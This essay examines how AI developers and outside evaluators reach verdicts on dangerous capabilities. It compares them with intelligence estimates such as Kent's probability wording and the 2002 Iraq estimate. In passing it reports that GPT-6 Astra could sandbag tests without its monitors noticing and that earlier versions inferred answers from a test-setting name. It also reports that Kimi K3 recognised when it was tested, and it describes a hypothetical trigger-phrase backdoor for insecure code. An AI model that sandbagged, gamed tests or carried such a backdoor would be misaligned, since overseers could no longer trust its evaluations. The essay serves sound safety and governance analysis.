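The verdict on Claude Opus 4 and the first verdict on Astra are precautionary classifications. The main advantage of this approach is speed. If OpenAI had waited for proof, Astra would have spent another 25 days under controls that the company already thought might be inadequate. Precaution also makes it less tempting to explain away a worrying result, since a company can protect its model without first admitting that it is dangerous.

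The disadvantage of a verdict like "we can't rule it out" is that readers may not learn how close the model is to the threshold. The verdict could describe a model that is almost certainly dangerous, one that is probably harmless, or one that nobody has tested properly. A government or a hospital would need to respond differently to each, although the developer applies the same safeguards to all three.

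Precautionary classifications can also last a long time. OpenAI replaced its "cannot rule out" with a firm conclusion in less than four weeks. Anthropic was still uncertain about Claude Opus 4 nine months after its release, according to *Rewriting Threshold Classification under Uncertainty* (Samadi, 2026), a technical writer's analysis of a passage in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In that passage, Anthropic attributed its uncertainty to differences between attackers, disagreement among experts about how much practical know-how matters, and the need to use proxy tasks. Much of the difference between the two cases is probably due to the capability being tested. Experts can let a model attack a real browser in a laboratory and see whether the attack works, but they can't let people make a real biological weapon.

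By February, Anthropic was using Opus 4 as the reference point for other models and applying ASL-3 safeguards to any model with similar or greater general capabilities. The company relied mainly on automated tests for the comparison and kept its expensive uplift trials for weaker models that might need only the lighter safeguards. This avoids trials that can't change which safeguards a model receives. But it also makes the most capable models, which the public has most reason to want answers about, the least likely to go through the trials that could provide those answers. Samadi suggests that Anthropic should describe the ASL-3 classification as a precautionary decision based on imperfect evidence, so that readers don't mistake it for a measurement of risk. Publishing a rough probability alongside the classification would also help.

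### Do the reports support the verdicts?

Critics complained that the companies' 2025 reports listed scores and then announced a conclusion, with little explanation of how the scores supported it. This was a fair criticism of OpenAI's report on its o3 model. The model matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, yet OpenAI kept it below the High threshold without explaining why or saying what score would have changed that decision. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison, so readers couldn't tell whether the model was weaker than an expert.

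The Astra system card is considerably better in this respect. On a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, for instance, OpenAI set the line for the High level at 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile of a group of 12. Astra scored 48%, or 63% after an adjustment for refusals. For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI gave a number for each of four tests based on laboratory data:

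| What the model had to predict | GPT-6 Astra (best result) | Critical line |
|---|---|---|
| Whether altered virus shells would assemble | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations would affect a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which coronaviruses could enter which animals' cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations would appear as viruses of bacteria evolved (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra was below the line on all four tests. It came closest on the virus-shell test, where its score was almost identical to its predecessor's. The connection between these lines and a biological attack is still weak. For the three newer tests, OpenAI relied on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it acknowledged that choosing a number was difficult. It called the lines preliminary and left open what it would conclude if a model passed one test and failed the other three.

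A fifth test, which OpenAI was retiring, shows that a low score may not reflect a lack of knowledge. The model was given sets of five protein designs and had to pick out those that would bind to a target. OpenAI's threshold was 30%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%, and Astra scored zero. Each set contained exactly one correct design, so someone who knew this could have scored about 20% by guessing. Astra had not been told how many were correct, which may be why it did so badly, so its zero is poor evidence that it knows less biology than its predecessor. OpenAI also found that some earlier versions of the model had worked out from the name of a setting in the test software that there was only one right answer.

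Sandbagging is another reason for caution about low scores. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without its monitors noticing. OpenAI found this in exercises where it pushed the model to evade the monitors, so the finding doesn't show that Astra held back on the biology tests. But it does make the absence of any signs of sandbagging less reassuring, and OpenAI didn't discuss what this meant for the biology scores.

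MIRI has published a broader criticism of the companies' safety policies. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed the policies that five developers had in early 2025. They object that none provided for assigning any probabilities, and that all neglected the chance that a test would miss a dangerous ability. They argue that several treated the best performance seen in testing as the most a model could do. To make the point, they inserted missing words into the companies' sentences. For example, Google DeepMind had written about models that "pose risks of severe harm", when it could only know which models it had assessed as posing such risks.

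On 1 September OpenAI wrote that it "now believe[s]" Astra meets the threshold. Two days later, the system card's overview said that Astra "meets our Critical threshold", although the detailed section still had "we believe". Collman and colleagues would be right to notice the missing words, but the omission does little harm when the verdict leads to stronger safeguards. It would matter much more in a statement that a model was below a threshold.

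The 2026 documents disclose more about false negatives than the policies MIRI reviewed. OpenAI published the contamination and the faulty tests along with the scores, and Anthropic described its uncertainty about real-world risk as significant. Neither company has given a probability with these verdicts. Collman and colleagues want developers to give one even if it is a guess, and point out that NASA often publishes both its estimated probability of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would stop.

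Barrett and colleagues give good reasons to distrust a single figure for a whole safety case. But their objections are much weaker against a rough estimate for one premise, such as an 85% chance that the testers matched the attacker. An outside expert can dispute that number, and unlike a phrase such as "significant uncertainty", it can turn out to be wrong. If another team later draws out much more ability, everyone can see that the estimate was too high. Over several models, a developer would build a record of how accurate its estimates had been.

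### The parts of a well-qualified verdict

The invented biology example from earlier, with three graduates who need help with failed laboratory work, can show what a better verdict would contain. Suppose the model gets 40 of the 200 questions right, or 20%, which is below the trigger of 28%. The verdict might read:

- **Claim:** The model can't diagnose failed laboratory work well enough to get a group like this past the point where it would otherwise give up.
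- **Version tested:** The final model, with its refusals removed.
- **Conditions:** Web search, three attempts per question, and fine-tuning that cost $50,000, which is more than the group could afford.
- **Confidence:** The upper 95% bound on the score is about 25%. The evaluators put the chance that they drew out as much ability as the group could at 85%.
- **Main doubt:** The questions ask for one answer at a time, and weeks of conversation with the model might help a novice more.
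- **Expiry:** Six months from the date of the test, or sooner if the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools.
- **What would change it:** Another team scoring 28% or more with the same model, or a trial in which the model clearly helps novices finish the procedure.

The claim is deliberately narrow, covering one kind of group and one obstacle. Claiming that "this model is safe" would require evidence about every threat. Barrett and colleagues observe that a developer can make a very strong claim, such as that a model poses no cyber risk, or a weaker one in which it can have more confidence.

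The version matters because companies often test several. In the Astra system card, some results come from pre-release copies and some from copies trained not to refuse. OpenAI's ExploitBench results from 1 September reflect a level of cyber access that ordinary users don't get. Someone who applies a score to the wrong version could easily overestimate or underestimate what a customer can do with the product.

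Confidence has two parts in the example because the statistical bound doesn't cover the testers' skill. A reader who saw only the bound would think the verdict much more reliable than it is.

An expiry date means somebody has to review the verdict, even if nothing dramatic has happened. Attackers may have learned to use the model better, or the price of fine-tuning may have fallen enough that the three graduates can now afford it.

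A developer will be most reluctant to write the last item, because rivals and critics can look for exactly that evidence. It is also the easiest item to check. If another team scores 35% and the developer keeps its verdict, the developer has to explain publicly why a result it had said would change its mind did not.

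## How testing a model differs from an intelligence estimate

A developer can run its own model as often as it likes. A government worried about a model in a foreign company's data centre can't run it at all, so it needs an intelligence estimate. An estimate is a judgement about something that analysts cannot examine, and they build it from partial sources, some of which may be deceptive. The two kinds of work compare as follows:

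| | Testing a model | Estimating |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Evaluators run the model | Analysts work from fragments, such as satellite images, intercepted messages and informants |
| Repeatability | Evaluators can repeat an attempt thousands of times | Most events happen once, and an informant may disappear |
| Control of conditions | Evaluators choose the task, tools and budget | Analysts take the evidence as it comes |
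| Error rates | Evaluators can try the test on a model known to have the ability, though few do | Analysts can compare old judgements with events, often years later |
| Deception | A model may hold back, but evaluators can retrain it or change the stakes | A government can hide evidence or plant false evidence |
| Checks by others | Another team can repeat the test if it has the model and the tasks | Outsiders rarely see the sources |

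Evaluators' direct access to the model explains most of the other differences. If a model scores a suspicious zero on a hacking exercise, they can give it a better tool and test it again the same afternoon. An analyst who sees an unexplained lorry in a satellite photograph may have to wait weeks for another. But an informant may know things that no test of a model could reveal, such as whether a government intends to use the model and how many hackers that government employs.

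### Putting odds into words

Intelligence analysts worked for decades on how to word uncertain conclusions so that readers understand them, a problem that AI developers now face. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, a senior CIA estimator, imagined an officer describing an aerial photograph. The officer first reports a new airfield, which is as close to fact as intelligence gets. He then says it is almost certainly a military airfield, a judgement based on evidence such as the aircraft parked there. Finally, he says the country will probably lengthen the runways, although its leaders may not have decided yet. Kent observed that the most important passages in intelligence writing consist mostly of judgements, because governments guard the facts that others most want.

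An AI evaluation contains the same mixture of fact, judgement and forecast. Evaluators may record that a model completed a simulated attack three times out of ten, judge that it could attack a real company, and forecast that criminals will use it that way.

Kent became interested in wording after a misunderstanding. In March 1951 he and his colleagues warned that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what odds they meant, Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues, who had all approved the sentence, what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

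Kent and a colleague responded by attaching numbers to words. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about six points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12. They reserved "possible" for important matters on which analysts had too little evidence to give any odds, and they banned modifiers like "serious". Kent never got the whole vocabulary adopted. Some colleagues, whom he called "poets", thought it gave language false precision and that many readers would miss the intended meaning anyway. Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* supported both camps, with general agreement about "probable" and much disagreement about other expressions.

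By Kent's rules, "we cannot rule it out" means the same as "possible" on its own. That fits OpenAI's first verdict on GPT-6 Astra, which the company reached after only a few days of tests. Its later statement that it "now believes" Astra meets the Critical threshold is harder to interpret. Kent listed "we believe" as a synonym for "probable", so a reader using his table would take it to mean a 63% to 87% chance, but OpenAI may have meant something much closer to certainty.

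American intelligence agencies now have an official vocabulary. The National Intelligence University traces it to a law that Congress passed in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a badly mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) set out the rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203, first issued in 2007 and last approved in June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*. Under ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), analysts who express a likelihood in words must use these terms:

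| Terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts must also separate likelihood, which is how probable something is, from confidence, which is how good the basis for that judgement is. Somebody who has tossed a coin a thousand times can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is about 50%. Somebody who has never seen the coin might also say 50%, but with low confidence, because a few tosses could change their mind. ODNI forbids analysts to state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers easily confuse the two. It also wants them to distinguish evidence from assumptions, consider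 other explanations, and name the signs that would change their judgement.

The official probability terms are too coarse for some AI verdicts. A developer might reasonably release a model with a 1% chance of being dangerous but hold back one with a 4% chance. Both chances count as "remote", so the developer also needs the number.

### Kimi K3, tested and rewritten

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before the model became available for anyone to download and run. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted at the time.

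One was ExploitBench, the set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, the most capable earlier open-weight model. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of either test.

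These samples are small. Forty-one failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 7% on similar tasks, and one success in ten attempts is compatible with a rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. The institutes acknowledged that their figure for Kimi K3's overall hacking ability was less precise than their figures for other models, because it came from ExploitBench alone.

They concluded that Kimi K3 performed "significantly below" the leading models, and that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. An analyst following ODNI's rules might have put the verdict like this:

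> Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a small company network in one of ten attempts, and never ran its own code on the target in 41 browser-engine tasks. The model can very likely break into some small, poorly defended networks without human guidance, once an attacker has given it a way in. It very likely cannot do the same to well-defended networks. Confidence in the first judgement is moderate, because the simulated network had no active defenders. Confidence in the second is low, because the institutes ran only some of their tests. Both judgements assume that better tools would not greatly change the results. A success against active defenders would be a reason to revise the second.

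The odds here are invented, since the institutes gave none. The institutes moved from a single success to a general statement about real networks, then listed ways the simulation was easier than reality, such as having no penalty for setting off alarms. A reader can't tell how much that list should weaken the statement, but an analyst who has to write down odds must decide. The rewritten verdict also separates two questions. A government comparing countries wants to know whether Kimi K3 is behind American models, while a small company with poor defences wants to know whether the model could break into its network.

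Once the model was available to download, other people could test it. Anzen Research, a little-known auditing group, published all its logs and settings so others could repeat its work. It found that filters added by the company hosting the model had affected some of its figures for refusals and knowledge. An evaluator who tested through only one host could easily have missed this.

Teams that test models directly can still rank them in different orders. In November 2026 the Israeli company A Security tested models as part of its own hacking system, which searched for flaws planted in web applications. Two other Chinese open-weight models matched or beat five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. This doesn't contradict the Kimi K3 result, because the models and the tasks were different. But no one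 of these tests is enough to establish that Chinese models in general are behind at hacking.

### The October 2002 estimate on Iraq

The dispute over Iraq's weapons allows an unusually direct comparison between estimating and inspecting, because analysts and inspectors studied the same country within months of each other and searchers later established much of the truth.

In September 2002, during a debate about military action against Iraq, members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies. The agencies had never produced one devoted to Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the committee's later inquiry. They finished this one by 1 October, when UN inspectors had been out of Iraq for almost four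 years.

The National Intelligence Council's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) stated flatly that Iraq "has chemical and biological weapons". The agencies had high confidence in this, but it was a judgement, and in Kent's terms they had worded it as though it were a fact. They thought that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. They admitted that they had little specific information about Iraq's chemical stockpile, yet judged that it was probably at least 100 metric tons and possibly as much as 500.

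The agencies blamed the gaps in their evidence on Iraqi concealment. That was reasonable, since it emerged after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had hidden a great deal. But it also meant that a lack of evidence could hardly count against their conclusion, because analysts would have seen little whether Iraq was hiding its weapons well or had none.

Some agencies dissented in the document itself. The State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons, but it saw no compelling evidence of a comprehensive effort to get them and refused to predict when he might succeed. The main dispute was over high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy's experts thought they probably were not, though the department agreed that the nuclear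 programme had restarted. INR thought the tubes were much more likely to be for artillery rockets, partly because Iraq wanted so many and made so little effort to keep the purchases secret. INR also called reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa "highly dubious".

On 4 October 2002 the CIA published an unclassified paper on the same subject, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*. The classified estimate opened with "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, but the public paper began "Iraq has continued". The Australian Parliament later reprinted the classified judgements and marked the wording missing from the public version. OpenAI similarly dropped "we believe" from the overview of Astra's system card, but the CIA's omission made the case for war look firmer.

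### What the inspectors found

UN inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002 under Hans Blix, the head of the inspection body UNMOVIC. By mid-February they had made more than 400 unannounced inspections at more than 300 sites, almost always with prompt access. In *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, Blix (2003) reported that they had found no weapons of mass destruction, only a small number of empty chemical munitions that Iraq should have declared. Results so far from their chemical and biological samples were consistent with Iraq's declarations.

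Because the inspectors were in Iraq, they could check specific claims. US Secretary of State Colin Powell had shown the Security Council satellite images suggesting that Iraq had cleaned up a munitions depot before an inspection. Blix pointed out that the two images were taken several weeks apart, and that the movement of munitions could just as easily have been routine.

Inspectors also confirmed part of the estimate. The agencies had said that Iraq's missiles exceeded the UN's range limit of 150 kilometres, with one variant of the Al Samoud perhaps reaching 300. Inspectors found that the Al Samoud 2 exceeded the limit, though its longest test flight had covered 183 kilometres.

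The most important corrections concerned nuclear weapons. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the UN Security Council (2003) that the agency's inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. They had examined the aluminium tubes and thought it highly unlikely that Iraq could have adapted them for centrifuges. They had also established that documents describing a uranium deal between Iraq and Niger were not authentic.

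Blix still would not declare that Iraq had no chemical or biological weapons. In January, he gave part of the reason in *An Update on Inspection* (Blix, 2003). Iraq had declared using 19,500 chemical bombs in its war with Iran, but an Iraqi air force document recorded only 13,000. The missing 6,500 would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. In February, he warned the Council not to jump to the conclusion that this agent existed, but said nobody could rule it out. He said his inspectors knew Iraqi industry well, but "we do not know every cave and corner".

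This was a verdict of "not ruled out", for much the same reasons an AI evaluator might give. The inspectors had searched a limited number of places, and a weapon could have been somewhere else. The Security Council had also put the burden of proof on Iraq, requiring it either to hand over weapons or to provide convincing evidence that it had destroyed them, while Iraq wanted the benefit of the doubt.

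That burden can be impossible to meet even for someone telling the truth. Iraq said that it had poured anthrax and chemical ingredients into the ground in 1991, and Blix's experts doubted that anyone could still measure how much. Documents and witnesses might have helped, and in February Iraq supplied the names of 83 people it said had helped destroy chemical weapons. The developer of a harmless AI model can be in a similar position if no available test can show that the model is below a threshold.

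Governments wanted an answer faster than the inspectors could provide one. According to the United Nations, Blix told the Council on 7 March that the remaining work would take months, not weeks or years. The inspectors left Iraq eleven days later, and the war began the next day (Blix, 2003, *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations*).

The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, searched Iraq after the invasion. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had no active nuclear weapons programme. The team found a small number of old chemical munitions but no stockpile. However, it thought Saddam Hussein had hoped to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended.

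Blix's verdict was sound even though the stockpiles didn't exist, because it described the evidence he had. The mistake was to read "unaccounted for" as "hidden". Someone who learns that a developer "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability can make the same mistake by concluding that the model has it.

### Was the estimate politicized?

Politicization means bending an assessment, or its presentation, toward what those in power prefer. The political scientist Joshua Rovner distinguishes direct and indirect forms in *Fixing the Facts* (2011). Direct politicization means openly pressing analysts to change their conclusions, for example by threatening their careers. Indirect politicization means letting them know which conclusions would be welcome, perhaps through public statements or repeated questions about the same finding, without asking for a change.

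Intelligence officers can also politicize their own work. For instance, a manager who favours a policy may approve drafts that support it and keep sending the others back for more evidence. ODNI's rules cover this too, since they forbid analysts to shape an assessment to promote anyone's agenda or policy. Analysts who think someone has broken these rules can complain to an ombudsman.

Official inquiries into the Iraq estimate found no direct politicization of the analysts' judgements. The Senate Intelligence Committee looked into allegations involving State Department and Defense Intelligence Agency staff, and reported in 2004 that it had found no evidence of officials pressuring analysts to change their judgements about Iraq's weapons. A presidential commission reached a similar conclusion in 2005, but added that analysts had worked in an environment that did not encourage scepticism.

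Critics think this environment was itself a form of pressure. Rovner argues that leaders who had publicly committed to a hard line on Iraq needed intelligence to support it, and that the agencies' judgements became more certain as the commitment grew. Paul Pillar, then the senior intelligence officer for the Middle East, has also described the influence as subtle, because analysts knew what policymakers wanted to hear without being given an order.

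The inquiries relied heavily on asking analysts whether anyone had pressured them. This is less likely to reveal subtle influence than threats, because people may not notice subtle influence or want to admit it. But subtle influence is also very hard to disprove, and the mistake has another plausible explanation. Analysts had underestimated Iraq's weapons before 1991 and had good reason not to do so again. Blix noted that many governments' intelligence services were convinced that the weapons existed, and some of those governments opposed the war. Political pressure therefore seems unlikely to have created the belief, though it may have done more to remove doubts from officials' statements of it.

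### Models that outsiders cannot run

Governments can check claims about an open-weight foreign model by downloading and testing it. With a closed model, they can test only the version its owner lets the public use, which may include filters and limits. With an unreleased model, they have to rely on intelligence estimates.

The sources for such estimates are often poor. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese laboratories withhold the details of their internal safety tests and have no whistleblower policies. He therefore searched their technical papers for incidents. The papers described AI agents exploiting network access that the test environments already allowed, but none disclosed an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment. An outsider can't tell from the papers alone whether no agent has done so or the laboratories chose not to publish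 it.

Governments may also lose some of the access they have now. Shen (2026) reports in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts think China may soon change its rules on open-weight models because the models are becoming so capable. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, foreign governments would have to estimate abilities they can now measure.

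Existing measurements also go out of date. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in July that the British institute had found a shrinking gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models. According to Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5*, a newer Moonshot model later that year scored only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark. The Kimi K3 evaluation is therefore weak evidence of what Moonshot can do now.

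Direct tests do not always change people's minds. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones, yet people in Washington still worried that benchmarks were missing something or that China had a secret advantage. She thinks this anxiety leads people to overreact to selective evidence. This resembles the reasoning about Iraq, because someone who treats a strong score as proof of a threat and a weak score as proof of concealment will conclude that there is a threat whatever the test shows.

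The worry is sometimes reasonable. In a report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. For example, a developer could train a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contains a particular phrase, and testers who never typed the phrase would see nothing wrong. Part of the committee's report is classified, so outsiders can't check all of its evidence. People who suspect a hidden property can still make their claim more useful by saying what the property would cause a model to do and which test could show that they were wrong.

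### Where testing turns into estimating

Even an evaluator with full access to a model sometimes has to reason like an intelligence analyst. A model that may be sandbagging resembles an informant who may be lying, because either might be responding to the person collecting the evidence. Anzen Research found that Kimi K3 almost always recognised when it was being tested, even when it showed no sign of misbehaving.

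The evaluator is still much better placed than the analyst, because an evaluator can restart a model from exactly the same state, change one detail and compare the results. An analyst can't do this with an informant, who remembers earlier questions and may change his story. The evaluator can also train the model on the task to see whether its score rises suspiciously fast.

Evaluators risk treating every failure as a sign that the model is hiding a capability, just as the agencies took the failure to find weapons in Iraq to mean that they were hidden. To avoid this, evaluators can decide in advance what evidence they would expect if the model were sandbagging. If they find none of it, they should become less suspicious, especially if the same checks have detected sandbagging in models that researchers trained to do it.

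Claims about harm in the real world are always estimates, however good the tests are. Kimi K3's single success on The Last Ones is an observation, but whether it could break into a particular hospital depends on the hospital's defences, and how many hospitals criminals will attack with it depends on who the criminals are and what they want. Intelligence agencies and police forces may know far more about criminals than people who test models do. A good verdict needs both kinds of expertise, and its readers need to know which parts were measured.

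## Who issues the verdict and what they can see

Nearly every verdict on a dangerous capability comes from the company that built the model. Outsiders may run their own tests, check the company's reasoning or object in public, but how much they can add depends on what the company lets them see and publish.

### Inside the company

At OpenAI, employees test a model and write a report on its capabilities. Under the company's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads this report, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to release the model and may reject the recommendation. A committee of the board of directors oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. Employees can raise concerns that the company isn't following the framework. OpenAI began rewriting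 the framework in August 2026, so these roles may change.

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, decided together. Before releasing a model, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. Staff could report suspected breaches anonymously. Since then, Anthropic has begun publishing Risk Reports, in which it argues that the risks from its models are acceptable.

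In both arrangements, the people who can overrule a verdict are the least involved in the tests. A director who reads that a model scored 20% against a trigger of 28% can't tell from those numbers whether the testers had a month or a weekend. The testers know but don't make the decision, so the board's power to object is useful only if the directors hear the testers' doubts.

Outside assessment can help with this, though the Frontier Model Forum cautions that it complements rather than replaces a company's internal governance, because staff know their own systems best. The Forum considers outside assessment particularly valuable for models near a threshold, and for highly specialised or classified subjects where the developer may lack data or expertise.

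### What outsiders can see and do

The main groups of outsiders have quite different access and powers:

| | Outside evaluators | Government institutes | Auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Usually a nearly finished one, though a few evaluators now see unreleased models and training runs | Often one with reduced safeguards | May not run the model at all |
| Time | Often days, occasionally months | Up to 30 days before other partners under the American order, if the developer agrees | Depends on the contract |
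| Internal records | Whatever the developer shares | Whatever the developer shares, plus secret information about threats | Central to the work, including policies, logs and interviews |
| Right to publish | Depends on the contract, and often subject to approval or redactions | Depends on the agreement with the developer and on the institute's own government | Usually a summary, with the full report going to the company |
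| Power to stop a release | None | None of their own, though a government may act on their findings | None, unless a law or a customer requires a good result |

Time is often the tightest limit on evaluators. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and then got only four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for working conditions that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. The AI Security Institute's most intensive elicitation could take several weeks, so failing to find a capability in four days would be weak evidence that the model lacks it.

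Evaluators accept such terms because they have little choice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that refuses a short test loses its chance to see the model before release, and the company can ask another evaluator or skip outside testing.

Government institutes also depend on the companies' consent. In 2024, the American and British institutes ran their first joint pre-release test, on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American institute was working under voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the institutes compared the model with its predecessor and two OpenAI models. The comparison could show whether the new model was stronger than the others, but Anthropic did not have to act on the result.

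### From the finished model to the training run

A test just before release comes after the company has made most of its important choices, and the result may soon be out of date. UK AISI proposes testing throughout a model's life instead. It would test when a model in training overtakes the previous best, when the developer adds tools or fine-tuning after release, and when outside researchers find better ways to draw out a model's abilities.

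A model may recognize that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), which is another reason not to rely on a final test. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators therefore need deeper access, including to the model's internal workings.

A developer may have good evidence about its training process that it can't publish without helping competitors. Apollo Research suggests that an independent third party could review this evidence and report only the conclusion, which would make the developer's claim more credible. Apollo concedes that developers understand their own training runs much better than outsiders can. But it thinks outside specialists could develop expertise in detecting scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, and spread the cost over many developers. This would work only if such reviews became normal practice, and Apollo would benefit if they did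 because it sells or supplies this kind of expertise.

Evaluators had begun to review companies' written arguments before anyone worked inside the companies in this way. METR explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it did not yet have formal auditing arrangements with developers. By October 2025 it was reviewing a pilot risk report from Anthropic, with access to internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. The following May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating AI research.

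METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on evidence from an earlier review, including a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR wrote the update to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. A reviewer in this position can find mistakes in an argument but may never learn about a relevant document that nobody mentions.

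Embedded evaluation is meant to solve that problem by having evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that they can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about it and talk to the people involved. The announcement also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

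### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic withholds the architecture because METR's staff may also work with its competitors, but says it is generally willing to share such details after internal approval if the stakes justify it.

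Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes four conditions Anthropic set for this kind of work. Evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how tests can go wrong. They must be independent, holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. They also need access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. Anthropic doesn't fully meet its own condition of financial independence because it pays Accenture directly, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

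Not every evaluator gets METR's terms. Anthropic has three tiers:

- **Tier 1:** The evaluator investigates a narrow question with the access Anthropic chooses to give, and needs approval to publish.
- **Tier 2:** The evaluator sees more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, and the evaluator can challenge them publicly.
- **Tier 3:** The evaluator has employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those in Tier 2. Only METR had this access in October.

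SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Of the outside evaluators, its work bears most directly on Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 verdicts, but it is in Tier 1, which has the least access and the weakest right to publish. Anthropic has said it would consider expanding both after the review. Starting with limited access is a reasonable way to test whether a new partner can keep secrets, but until SecureBio's access expands, readers have to rely mostly on Anthropic for the verdicts about these weapons.

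Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison isn't perfect. The most important difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or make them leave, whereas Anthropic chose METR and gave it access voluntarily.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was a serious test of the right to publish. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other AI developers move faster.

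Earlier redactions had mattered much less. In March, METR (2026) considered five redactions in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It judged that publishing the redacted passages would have disadvantaged Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

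The subject probably explains much of the difference, because a company's rivals would like to know how it speeds up its research. But the November assessment shows a weakness in Apollo's proposal that a third party should report only its conclusion. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Other experts might have interpreted the evidence differently, but they can't see it. METR did publish a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

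### OpenAI's four assessors

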